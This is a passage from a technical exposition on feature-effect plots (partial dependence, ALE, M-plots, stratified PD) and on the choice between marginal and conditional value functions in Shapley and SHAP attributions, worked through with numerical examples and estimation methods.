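PD is zero because it pairs each $x_1$ with positive and negative values of $x_2$ equally often. For a given $x_1$, it gives the average prediction in a population where the features keep their marginal distributions but are independent. The M-plot gives the average prediction among real cases with that $x_1$. When $r$ is positive and $x_1$ is far from zero, $x_2$ usually has the same sign as $x_1$, so the product tends to be positive at both ends of the plot.

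ALE averages the local effect, which is $x_2$. With positive $r$, a small increase in $x_1$ tends to lower the prediction where $x_1$ is negative and raise it where $x_1$ is positive, so the accumulated curve is a parabola. The M-plot has a mean of $r$, so after centring it is $r(x_1^2 - 1)$, exactly twice the ALE curve. Half of the M-plot's slope comes from the response of $f$ to $x_1$, and the other half from the shift in $x_2$.

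All three calculations are correct, but $x_1x_2$ contains no separate part for $x_1$ that a curve could recover. Any division into single-feature effects and an interaction needs a convention. With PD, the single-feature effects are zero and the interaction is $x_1x_2$. With ALE, the function splits into

$$x_1x_2 = r + \tfrac{r}{2}(x_1^2 - 1) + \tfrac{r}{2}(x_2^2 - 1) + \Big[x_1x_2 - \tfrac{r}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)\Big] ,$$

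where the bracket is the interaction. Both divisions add up to the same function, so neither the function nor the data can show which is right.

Apley and Zhu are unsure whether single-feature effects are meaningful here, and advise looking at the interaction as well. In the bike data, their ALE interaction plot for hour and weather varied by about 110 rentals, nearly as much as the curve for weather alone. Bad weather reduced rentals most during rush hours, which neither single-feature curve could show.

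The product also illustrates their warning against reading an ALE curve as the result of moving one feature across its whole range. The curve has the same height at $x_1 = -2$ and $x_1 = 2$, but moving a case with $x_2 = 1$ from $-2$ to 2 raises its prediction by 4. The curve doesn't show this change because it joins local effects computed from different cases. Molnar's chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* goes further and rejects any interpretation across intervals when the features are strongly correlated. Apley and Zhu defend joining the intervals because it gives the correct curve for an additive function, but they defend it only for cases whose features jointly stay within the data.

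*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) computes importance scores by accumulating local effects along many separate paths through the data, without averaging them first, and measuring how much the resulting curves vary. Positive and negative local effects therefore do not cancel out.

### Is ALE defective?

Grömping calls ALE plots "defective" because they include part of an interaction in the curve for a single feature. *Model Interpretation (2018)* had already demonstrated this behaviour in a simulation where $x_1$ was uniform between $-1$ and 1, $x_2$ was $-x_1$ plus a little noise, and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ plus noise. Up to a constant, the correct PD curve for $x_1$ is $x_1$, the ALE curve is $x_1 - x_1^2/2$, and the M-plot is $-x_1^2$. A neural network with an $R^2$ of 0.911, close to the theoretical limit of 0.912, reproduced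 the ALE and M-plot curves. Its PD curves bent slightly where they should have been straight, which the paper attributes to extrapolation.

Apley and Zhu defended ALE's parabola for $x_1x_2$ by arguing that an interaction can appear in the single-feature effects when features are correlated. Grömping replies that the same argument would also justify including the effects of correlated features in the M-plot. In her view, ALE has the same flaw for local changes that the M-plot has for the function itself, and PD is the only conceptually convincing method of the three. Unlike PD, ALE recovers the shape of each factor in a product only if the features are independent.

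Her comparison with the M-plot is right about the mechanism but overstates how similar the results are. The M-plot mixes effects even without an interaction, and it can slope for a feature that the model ignores. ALE does neither. Her own example, $f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$, shows the difference in size:

| Correlation | PD slope for $x_2$ at 50 | ALE slope at 50 | M-plot slope at 50 | ALE slope at 60 |
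|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | $-1.66$ | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $0.9$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.86 |

At the average value of $x_2$, which is 50, ALE and PD agree whatever the correlation. Two standard deviations higher, at 60, they differ because the cases there have unusual values of $x_1$, and the effect of $x_2$ depends on $x_1$. The ALE slope of 0.14 is the correct average effect of a small change in $x_2$ for those cases. PD is still needed to average the effect over all cases.

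In his chapter, Molnar replies that ALE defines a single-feature effect differently from the linear formula. He considers this "not necessarily wrong", because it is unclear how to attribute an interaction when features are correlated, but he admits that the mismatch with the coefficients is unintuitive. As a rule of thumb, he prefers ALE to PD unless the features are uncorrelated and computing time does not matter.

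Grömping also objects that ALE requires ordered categories. For a feature such as city district, an analyst must first invent an order, for instance by placing districts with similar houses next to each other, and the order affects the curve.

### Separate curves for groups of rows

Grömping proposes a stratified PD plot to make PD more reliable for flexible models with correlated features. The analyst groups the rows by the value of a correlated feature, computes PD within each group, and draws each curve only over the plotted feature's range in that group. Each curve uses the same rows at every point, so it cannot rise or fall because the rows have changed, as the trimmed averages she rejects can.

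She applied this to the forest with the almost flat PD curve, dividing the data into quarters by $x_1$. The curves for $x_2$ rose in the upper three quarters and fell slightly in the lowest. This was a clear improvement, but the true function also rises in the lowest quarter, with an average slope of about 0.25. Some extrapolation remains within the groups because the inputs are still correlated there. For jointly normal data with a correlation of $-0.9$, the correlation is still about $-0.71$ within each outer quarter and $-0.37$ within each inner one.

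Her example with real data uses 392 cars, whose engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. She used a random forest to predict fuel economy, split the cars into five equal groups by horsepower, and drew a curve for displacement in each group. Predicted fuel economy fell as displacement rose, most steeply among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful. Grouping by horsepower also made the cars in each group more alike in weight and number of cylinders, because those features correlate with horsepower too.

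Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, use a decision tree to form the groups. To plot living area, for example, they would train a tree to predict the area from all the other features, without using the price. Within each leaf, the other features are of little further help in predicting the area, so giving one house the area of another is less likely to create an odd combination. They then draw an ordinary PD curve for each leaf, over the range of areas that occur there.

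Two kinds of tree were tried for forming the groups. Standard regression trees split the data into groups with different averages of the feature. Transformation trees can also separate groups that differ in the spread or shape of its distribution. A deeper tree removes more of the dependence between the feature and the others, but leaves fewer rows per group and more curves to read. If the feature is independent of the others, every group's curve has the same expected shape as the ordinary PD curve, but the curve for a group with a quarter of the rows has four times the variance.

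Molnar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example in which the outcome depends only on $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, is unused but has a correlation of about 0.72 with $x_1$. The M-plot for $x_2$ slopes upwards. A tree splits the data into four groups by $x_1$, and within each group the curve for $x_2$ is flat. The curves lie at different heights, and the groups with higher $x_1$ also tend to have higher $x_2$. The plot thus shows separately that the model does not respond to $x_2$ and that predictions are higher on average where $x_2$ is high. Averaging the four curves into one conditional curve would mix these facts again, as the M-plot does, so Molnar and colleagues advise against it.

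One of their experiments measured how well different ways of replacing a feature's values preserve the joint distribution. It covered 42 data sets, with up to ten features from each and 30 repetitions. Shuffling within the leaves of deep transformation trees had an average rank of 3.51, where lower is better. Moving rows to the ends of ALE's intervals averaged 4.61, and shuffling the whole column averaged 6.82. Trees with only two levels of splits, and so at most four groups, did about as well on average as knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features designed to preserve the joint distribution.

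In a second experiment, Molnar and colleagues compared the curves with the predictions of random forests on six data sets. For each row, they took the squared difference between the curve's height at the row's feature value and the model's prediction. On the wind data, the average error was 44.8 for both PD and ALE, and about 26 for group curves from two-level trees. On the earthquake data, all methods had the same error to two decimals.

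This test is a poor measure of how well a method isolates one feature. Group curves have an advantage because the choice of group already uses information about the other features. Among single curves, the M-plot gets the best possible score because it is the least-squares approximation to $f$ from one feature, but it also mixes effects the most.

The benefit of grouping is clearer in their application, where a random forest predicted daily bike rentals from 731 days of data. Both PD and ALE rose with temperature up to about 25 °C and then fell. A tree split the days by season and humidity. Temperature had no effect on the predictions for humid summer days and a slightly negative effect for drier summer days. The method also worked for season, a categorical feature. An ordinary PD plot showed about 1,000 fewer rentals in winter and hardly any difference between the other seasons. Within groups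 of days with similar temperatures, the seasons differed much more, especially on cold days.

The groups work less well if a feature depends on many others, because a small tree cannot split on all of them. In simulations of conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values within each leaf, the tree-based groups were far more accurate than competing methods when the dependence was non-linear and involved few features. When one feature was a sum of many others, predicting it with a random forest and adding a random error to the prediction usually worked better.

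A tree built this way can also miss interactions, because its splits depend only on how the features are related to one another. For $f = x_1x_2$ with correlated features, a split at $x_2 = 0$ would produce one PD line with a slope of about $+0.8$ and another with a slope of about $-0.8$, revealing the interaction that the single flat line hides. If the features are independent, the tree has no basis for splitting, and the flat line remains. GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, instead forms groups in which the feature's effect varies less from row to row. It can draw either PD or ALE curves within those groups, but with PD curves it does not specifically choose groups that reduce extrapolation.

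## The value function in Shapley attribution

Effect plots show how predictions vary with a feature across many cases. Shapley values show how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, such as the one that led to an applicant's loan being rejected. They divide the gap between that prediction and the average prediction among the features. Calculating them requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, so the analyst must choose between marginal and conditional distributions, as with the plots.

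### Sharing a total among players

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 in cooperative game theory. A game has a set of players, and any subset of them, including the empty set and the full set, is a coalition. A function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work.

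Suppose a company has two employees, Ana and Ben. Its profit is 0 if neither works, 40 if only Ana does, 20 if only Ben does, and 100 if both do. Ana raises the profit from 0 to 40 if she arrives first, and from 20 to 100 if she arrives second. Her Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 40 and 80, which is 60. Ben's contributions are 20 and 60, so his value is 40, and the two values add up to the profit of 100 when both work.

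Economists call the amount that a player adds to a coalition a marginal contribution. "Marginal" has its economic sense here and has nothing to do with marginal distributions. With $p$ players, the Shapley value of player $j$ is the average of $j$'s marginal contributions over all $p!$ orders of arrival. Since many orders place the same players ahead of $j$, we can group them:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

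$N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $j$. With three players, the weights are one third for the empty coalition, one sixth for each of the two other players alone, and one third for both together.

### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

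- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

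In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) use a later result by Peyton Young, who replaced the last two properties with monotonicity. If a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's share must be at least as large in the first game. In work on models, this property is usually called consistency.

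Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show what can happen without consistency. One small decision tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 10 to these predictions for patients with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20 for the first tree and 25 for the second.

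Saabas's older method follows a patient's path down the tree and assigns each change in the average prediction to the feature at that split. Consider a patient with both symptoms. The first tree splits on fever before cough, and the method gives cough 40 of the 60 points above the average. The second tree splits on cough before fever, and cough gets only 25 of 65 points, although this tree relies on it more. Shapley values average over both orders of the features and give cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

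As Lundberg and Lee (2017) word their conditions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consistency does not make symmetry redundant, although they claim it does. A rule that always introduced the features in alphabetical order would satisfy efficiency, consistency and their version of the null-player property but would not give Shapley values.

These properties determine how to share the total once the game $v$ is known, but they do not determine $v$ itself.

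### From a model to a game

To explain a prediction $f(x)$, we treat the features as players and set the value of the full coalition to $f(x)$. The value of a smaller coalition $S$ is harder to define, because $f$ needs all its inputs. Choosing a value function means deciding what $v(S)$ should be when only the features in $S$ are known.

One solution, known as Shapley regression values, is to train a separate model for every coalition. With ten features, that takes up to 1,024 models, and each may use the features differently from the model being explained. Another solution is to replace the missing features with fixed baseline values, such as zeros, but the result can depend on arbitrary coding choices. Chen and Covert's survey gives the example of a linear model that includes gender. With a baseline of zeros, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and $-10$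 if they code men as 1.

The two most common value functions average over the unknown features instead. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside $S$. The marginal value function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S} ,$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S} .$$

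We estimate the marginal version as we do PD, by writing the known values into a set of background rows. The unknown features in each row keep their original values, so they lose only their dependence on the known features, not on one another. The conditional version is much harder to estimate because it requires, for every possible $S$, rows that resemble the case on every feature in $S$.

Many authors call the marginal version interventional, because it corresponds to setting some inputs by hand. The intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the things in the world that they measure. The usual name for the conditional version is observational.

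The marginal and conditional value functions agree on the empty coalition, where both give the average prediction, and on the full coalition, where both give $f(x)$. Their Shapley values therefore sum to the same total, $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, and can differ only in how that total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

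### How single-feature coalitions relate to the plots

When the coalition contains only feature $j$, the two definitions reduce to the averages behind the two plots:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(\{j\}) = \mathrm{PD}(x_j), \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(\{j\}) = M(x_j) .$$

For a coalition of one feature, the marginal value function gives the height of the PD curve at the case's own value of that feature, and the conditional value function gives the height of the M-plot there. Coalitions of two or more features correspond to PD functions and M-plots of those features jointly.

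With two features, the Shapley formula has only two terms, each with a weight of one half:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x) - v(\{2\})\big] .$$

The first bracket is the curve for $x_1$ minus the average prediction. The second is the actual prediction minus the curve for $x_2$. If $f$ is additive and we use the marginal value function, the two brackets are equal, and $\phi_1$ is the PD curve for $x_1$ minus the average prediction. The same holds for an additive model with any number of features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a linear model the marginal value function gives $\phi_j = \beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the mean of feature $j$.

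With the conditional value function, the attribution for $x_1$ generally differs from the height of its own M-plot above the average, because the second bracket contains the M-plot of the other feature.

### Two attributions by hand

In the earlier linear example, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$, the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.7. The prediction at $(1, 1)$ is 0 and the average prediction is 1, so the feature attributions must sum to $-1$. Each feature has a marginal mean of 0 and a conditional mean of 0.7 given that the other equals 1.

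| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $1$ | $1$ |
| $x_1$ | $1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0 = 2$ | $1 + 1 - 2 \cdot 0.7 = 0.6$ |
| $x_2$ | $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$ | $1 + 0.7 - 2 = -0.3$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The marginal values give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(2 - 1) + (0 + 1)] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(-1 - 1) + (0 - 2)] = -2 ,$$

and the conditional values give

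$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(0.6 - 1) + (0 + 0.3)] = -0.05, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(-0.3 - 1) + (0 - 0.6)] = -0.95 .$$

Both pairs add up to $-1$. The marginal attributions match the two terms of the formula. In the conditional calculation, learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected prediction by 0.4, because a high $x_1$ suggests a high $x_2$. Learning it second raises the expected prediction by only 0.3, because the expected value of $x_1$ was already 0.7 given $x_2 = 1$. The conditional attribution to $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, so it is close to zero.

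Now suppose the model does not use the second feature, so $f = x_1$. The prediction at $(1, 1)$ is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

| Known features | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $x_2$ | $0$ | $0.7$ |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $1$ | $1$ |

The marginal attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0)] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1)] = 0 ,$$

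while the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.7)] = 0.65, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.7 - 0) + (1 - 1)] = 0.35 .$$

The unused feature, $x_2$, receives about a third of the credit. This is consistent with the null-player axiom because $x_2$ is a null player only in the marginal game. In the conditional game, knowing $x_2$ changes a coalition's value by moving the expected prediction from 0 to 0.7.

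The attributions in the first example follow from the second by additivity. A model equal to $x_1$ has conditional attributions of 0.65 and 0.35, and a model equal to $x_2$ has 0.35 and 0.65. Adding the first pair to $-2$ times the second gives $0.65 - 0.70 = -0.05$ and $0.35 - 1.30 = -0.95$. At $(1, 1)$, each feature's attribution is 65 per cent of its own term plus 35 per cent of the other's.

For any linear model of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the conditional attribution of the first is

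$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2) ,$$

and the second feature's attribution changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions produce different Shapley values whenever the features are dependent, which is too strong. In the first example, the amount transferred is zero wherever $x_2 = -2x_1$. At $(1, -2)$ both methods give 1 and 4, although they assign different values to the coalitions.

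Chen, Janizek and colleagues studied a similar case with three features, $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, at the point $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the formula above gives them attributions of $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

They also found that an unused feature can receive credit in real data. Using US health survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The marginal attribution of body mass index was zero for everyone. When they included it among the features to be explained, it received nonzero conditional attributions, and those of the other features became relatively smaller. The result of a conditional analysis therefore depends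 on which unused features the analyst includes.

### Attributions across many cases

Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed plotting each case's attribution for a feature against the feature's value, as an alternative to the PD plot. In the first linear example, the marginal attributions for $x_1$ all lie on a line with slope $+1$, which is the centred PD curve. The conditional attributions are $0.3x_1 - 0.35x_2$, so cases with the same $x_1$ are spread vertically by their $x_2$ values. The average conditional attribution at each $x_1$ has a slope of about 0.06, while the M-plot has a slope of $-0.4$. An analyst who read the scatter plot as an M-plot would miss the downward trend in the predictions.

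Interactions make the attributions differ from the plots even when the value function is marginal. For the product $f = x_1x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, both PD curves are flat at zero. At $(2, 1)$ the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0.7, so each feature has a marginal attribution of 0.65. The conditional attributions are 1.7 for $x_1$ and $-0.4$ for $x_2$. The attribution for $x_2$ is negative because the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 2$ is 1.4, so learning that $x_2$ is only 1 lowers the expected prediction from 2.8 to 2.

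### How SHAP came to include both versions

Most people meet Shapley attribution through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. They defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ and suggested two optional simplifications for computing them. The first assumes that the features are independent, which replaces the conditional distribution with the marginal one. The second assumes that the model is linear, so one can set the unknown features to their means and call the model once.

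Kernel SHAP, the paper's estimator for arbitrary models, obtains all the attributions from a single weighted regression over coalitions. It still needs a value for each coalition, and under the independence assumption that value is the marginal one. For $f = x_1$ in the example above, the conditional definition gives 0.65 and 0.35, while the marginal calculation gives 1 and 0. Chen, Covert and colleagues, who include both original authors, say the substitution was made because conditional expectations are difficult to compute. Some researchers later defended the marginal value function as the better choice rather than just an approximation to the conditional one, and the two are still debated.

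### Tree SHAP's path-dependent option

The 2018 paper introduced Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees, which estimates the coalition values from the trees themselves. To find $v(S)$, the algorithm starts at the top of a tree. If the feature at a split is in $S$, it follows the branch the case would take. If not, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each. The paper's faster version handles all coalitions in one pass and can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

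This option is called "tree path dependent" in the SHAP software. It needs no background data because the trees already store the row counts. Lundberg, Erion and Lee described the weights as the share of training rows matching the known features that fall into each leaf, which would make the result a conditional expectation. That description is not generally correct, as the ten houses from the first section show.

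Four in five of the 50-square-metre houses have two rooms and the rest have six. At 150 square metres the shares are reversed. A tree with four leaves can reproduce the prices $100 + x_1 + 20x_2$ exactly. Suppose the tree splits on area first and then on rooms, and we explain the price of a two-room house of 50 square metres. The prediction is 190 and the average is 280.

If only the area is known, the algorithm goes to the branch of small houses and weights its two leaves by 4/5 and 1/5, which gives 206, the conditional expectation. If only the number of rooms is known, the algorithm reaches the area split first and weights the two branches equally. This gives 240, the marginal value, whereas the average among two-room houses is 210. If the tree splits on rooms first, the pattern is reversed.

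| Calculation | $v$(area) | $v$(rooms) | Attribution to area | Attribution to rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 230 | 240 | $-50$ | $-40$ |
| Conditional | 206 | 210 | $-47$ | $-43$ |
| Path-dependent, area split first | 206 | 240 | $-62$ | $-28$ |
| Path-dependent, rooms split first | 230 | 210 | $-35$ | $-55$ |

The two trees come from the same data and make identical predictions for every house, yet the path-dependent option attributes the low price mainly to area in one tree and mainly to rooms in the other. Neither result lies between the marginal and conditional attributions. With hundreds of trees that split in different orders, some of these differences may average out, but this is not guaranteed. The algorithm computes exact Shapley values for the game it defines, which is in general neither the marginal nor the conditional game.

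### The interventional option and the current default

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, presented the second option under the name Independent Tree SHAP. This method computes exact attributions against each row in a background set and averages them, which gives the Shapley values of the marginal value function for those rows. Lundberg and colleagues developed it partly to explain transformed outputs such as the model's loss. Averages over branches are not enough for this, because the loss of an average prediction is not the same as the average loss. The path-dependent method was still the default in the 2019 software.

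Later versions made the interventional method the nominal default. An older copy of the SHAP documentation lists it as the default but adds that the package uses the path-dependent method when the user supplies no data. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, a 2022 paper that proves how the algorithm works, likewise reports that the interventional method is the default when practitioners provide a reference data set.

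The current SHAP documentation for `TreeExplainer` lists "auto" as the default, an option added in version 0.47. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date that version to March 2025 and list 0.52.0, from May 2026, as the newest. With "auto", the package uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for the interventional method, whose running time grows in proportion to their number. Only the interventional method can explain probabilities or the loss rather than the model's raw output.

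In recent releases of shap, `TreeExplainer` defaults to the marginal value function only when the user supplies background data, a condition that descriptions of the software often leave out. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), for example, omits it when describing the marginal value function as the default. Calling `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` without background data gives path-dependent attributions. Another Python package, shapiq, also has a `TreeExplainer` class, and its default mode is path-dependent. Readers therefore cannot tell which value function lies behind a published chart of "SHAP values" for a forest or boosted-tree model unless the paper also reports the package, the option and any background data.

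## Estimating the conditional value function from data

An M-plot conditions on one feature, but most coalitions in a conditional Shapley calculation contain several. The values of these larger coalitions are hard to estimate because few data rows, if any, resemble a given case on many features at once.

### The size of the task

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ coalitions. The values of the empty and full coalitions need no conditioning, so there are $2^p - 2$ conditional expectations to estimate for every case we want to explain. That is 1,022 with ten features and more than a million with 20. Kernel SHAP can use a random sample of the coalitions, which reduces the number of conditional expectations but doesn't make any of them easier to estimate.

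Of the 1,022 coalitions, only ten contain a single feature, while 847 contain four or more. We cannot neglect the large ones, because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight.

Neighbours become less useful as the coalition grows. With independent features uniform on [0, 1], a cube that holds 5 per cent of the rows has sides of 0.55 for five features and 0.74 for ten. A cube with sides of 0.1 on five features would hold only one row in 100,000. The problem is less severe when the features are dependent. If five features are nearly copies of one another, rows that are close on one are close on all five.

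### Three neighbours, averaged over many rows

Neighbours can still work well if the aim is an average over the whole data set. *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (Broto, Bachoc and Depecker, 2018) uses them to estimate Shapley effects, which divide the variance of a model's output among its features instead of dividing a single prediction. The value of a coalition is the variance that its features explain, $\mathrm{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_S])$, which is the variance of the conditional value function across cases. Shapley effects are never negative, and they sum to one when divided by the total variance.

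In the linear example, $f = 1 + x_1 - 2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.7, the output has a variance of 2.2. Knowing $x_1$ alone explains 0.16 of that 2.2, and knowing $x_2$ alone explains 1.69. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives $x_1$ a share of $\tfrac12[0.16 + (2.2 - 1.69)] = 0.335$, or 15 per cent of the variance, and $x_2$ the other 85 per cent.

The more accurate of their two estimators, double Monte Carlo, measures the variance that the known features leave unexplained:

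1. Pick a row at random.
2. Find the three rows closest to it on the features in $S$. The row itself counts as one of them.
3. Compute the sample variance of the three predictions.
4. Repeat for many rows and average the variances.

Step 3 has two versions. The "mix" version replaces the known features in all three rows with the first row's values before calling the model, so it is a substituted-value estimate. The "knn" version uses the predictions for the three unchanged rows, so it is an observed-row estimate. Differences between the neighbours' known features therefore add to its estimate of the unexplained variance.

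Their second estimator, Pick-and-Freeze, uses only two neighbours. It multiplies the predictions for two inputs with the same known features but different values of the rest. If the two sets of remaining values are independent draws from the conditional distribution, the expected product is the square of the conditional mean. Averaging the products and subtracting the squared overall mean estimates the explained variance. In a simple example with two independent normal features, this estimator has about 4.4 times the variance of double Monte Carlo for the same number of predictions.

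Three neighbours are enough here because step 4 averages over many rows, whereas the bias-variance trade-off for a single point of an M-plot favoured dozens or hundreds. A variance computed from three normally distributed predictions has a standard deviation as large as the true variance. But if the neighbours match exactly on the known features, the sample variance is unbiased, so its errors tend to cancel across rows. Averaging over 1,000 independent rows would reduce the typical error to about 3 per cent. Averaging does not remove the bias from distant neighbours, which is a reason to use few neighbours.

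This advantage disappears when we explain a single prediction. In the linear example, an average over three neighbours has a standard error of about 0.8, while the attributions at $(1, 1)$ were $-0.05$ and $-0.95$.

### What the theory guarantees and what the test found

Broto and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the correct values as the sample grows, provided that $f$ is bounded and the features have a sufficiently regular distribution. Categorical features are allowed. For the speed of convergence they need stronger assumptions, including continuous features on a bounded region, a density that stays above zero there and a smooth $f$. The error then shrinks at least about as fast as

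$$N^{-1/(2d)} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of rows and $d$ the number of features conditioned on. For Pick-and-Freeze, $d$ is $|u|$, the size of the coalition $u$ in their notation. For double Monte Carlo it is $p - |u|$, because there they index each term by the features that remain unknown.

Halving this bound requires 4 times as many rows with one conditioning feature, 1,024 times as many with five, and 262,144 times as many with nine.

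Their simulation gave a much better result than these figures suggest. They used ten jointly normal features with a randomly generated covariance matrix, and the output was the sum of the features. Each estimate had a budget of 54,000 predictions. They compared the case where the distribution is known, which allows exact conditional draws, with the case where the analyst has only a sample of 10,000 rows.

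| Source of the conditional values | Summed squared error | Typical error per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution | 0.0059 | 2.4 percentage points |
| Neighbours, "mix" | 0.0066 | 2.6 percentage points |
| Neighbours, "knn" | 0.0074 | 2.7 percentage points |

The middle column gives the sum of the mean squared errors of the ten Shapley effects. The last column is the square root of a tenth of that sum, and can be compared with an average effect of 10 per cent. Most of the error was present even with exact draws, so it came from the limited number of predictions. Using neighbours added 12 per cent to the summed squared error in one version and 25 per cent in the other.

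The procedure divides its budget of starting rows equally among coalition sizes, so each single-feature coalition gets 200 rows but each of the 252 five-feature coalitions gets only about eight. Errors for individual coalitions can be large and still partly cancel in the Shapley effects, because each effect combines hundreds of them. A larger budget would reduce this noise, so the bias from using nearest neighbours would make up more of the total error.

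The bound describes the worst case. This test used a linear model and one covariance matrix, so it does not show that nearest neighbours would do as well for a model with strong curvature or interactions.

The estimates look less accurate on real data. Broto and colleagues fitted boosted trees, a generalised linear model and a random forest to 1,041 observations of ozone concentration and nine features. They then used the "knn" version to estimate the share of the variance in each model's predictions that the nine features explain. The correct answer is 1, because a model's inputs determine its predictions, but the estimates were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.90. Broto and colleagues took these values as a sign that the models had not overfitted, but the missing 7 to 10 per cent must come from neighbours that were not close enough on nine features. The "mix" version would have returned exactly 1, because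 it gives all three neighbours the same inputs.

The ranking of the features was probably unaffected. For all three models, the official temperature forecast and a physical model's ozone forecast had the two largest Shapley effects, and the other effects were much smaller. Computing all the effects took about five minutes per model.

### Distance weights for a single prediction

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, estimated the conditional value function for single predictions. They kept Kernel SHAP's weighted regression, which turns coalition values into attributions, and replaced only the assumption that the features are independent.

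Their empirical method gives each training row a weight that depends on its distance from the case on the known features:

$$D_S(x, x_i) = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_{i,S})^{\top} \Sigma_S^{-1} (x_S - x_{i,S})}{|S|}}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S(x, x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

$\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the known features. The distance is a scaled Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlation as well as units. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.7, the points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are equally far from the origin in standardised Euclidean distance, but their scaled Mahalanobis distances are 0.77 and 1.83. The second is larger because $(1, -1)$ goes against the correlation and is therefore further from the typical cases.

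The estimate of $v(S)$ is a weighted average of predictions. Each prediction takes the known features from the case and the unknown features from one row of the data, so this is a substituted-value estimate. Using only the rows with the largest weights, for example enough to make up 90 per cent of the total weight, saves time.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls the trade-off between bias and variance, as $k$ does for nearest neighbours. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the row weights approach equality and the estimate approaches the marginal value function.

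Aas and colleagues choose $\sigma$ with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards weighted averages that fit the predictions closely and penalises those that rely on few rows. The full version requires a separate search for every coalition and every case. A faster version uses one $\sigma$ for all coalitions of the same size, and the fastest sets $\sigma$ to 0.1 throughout.

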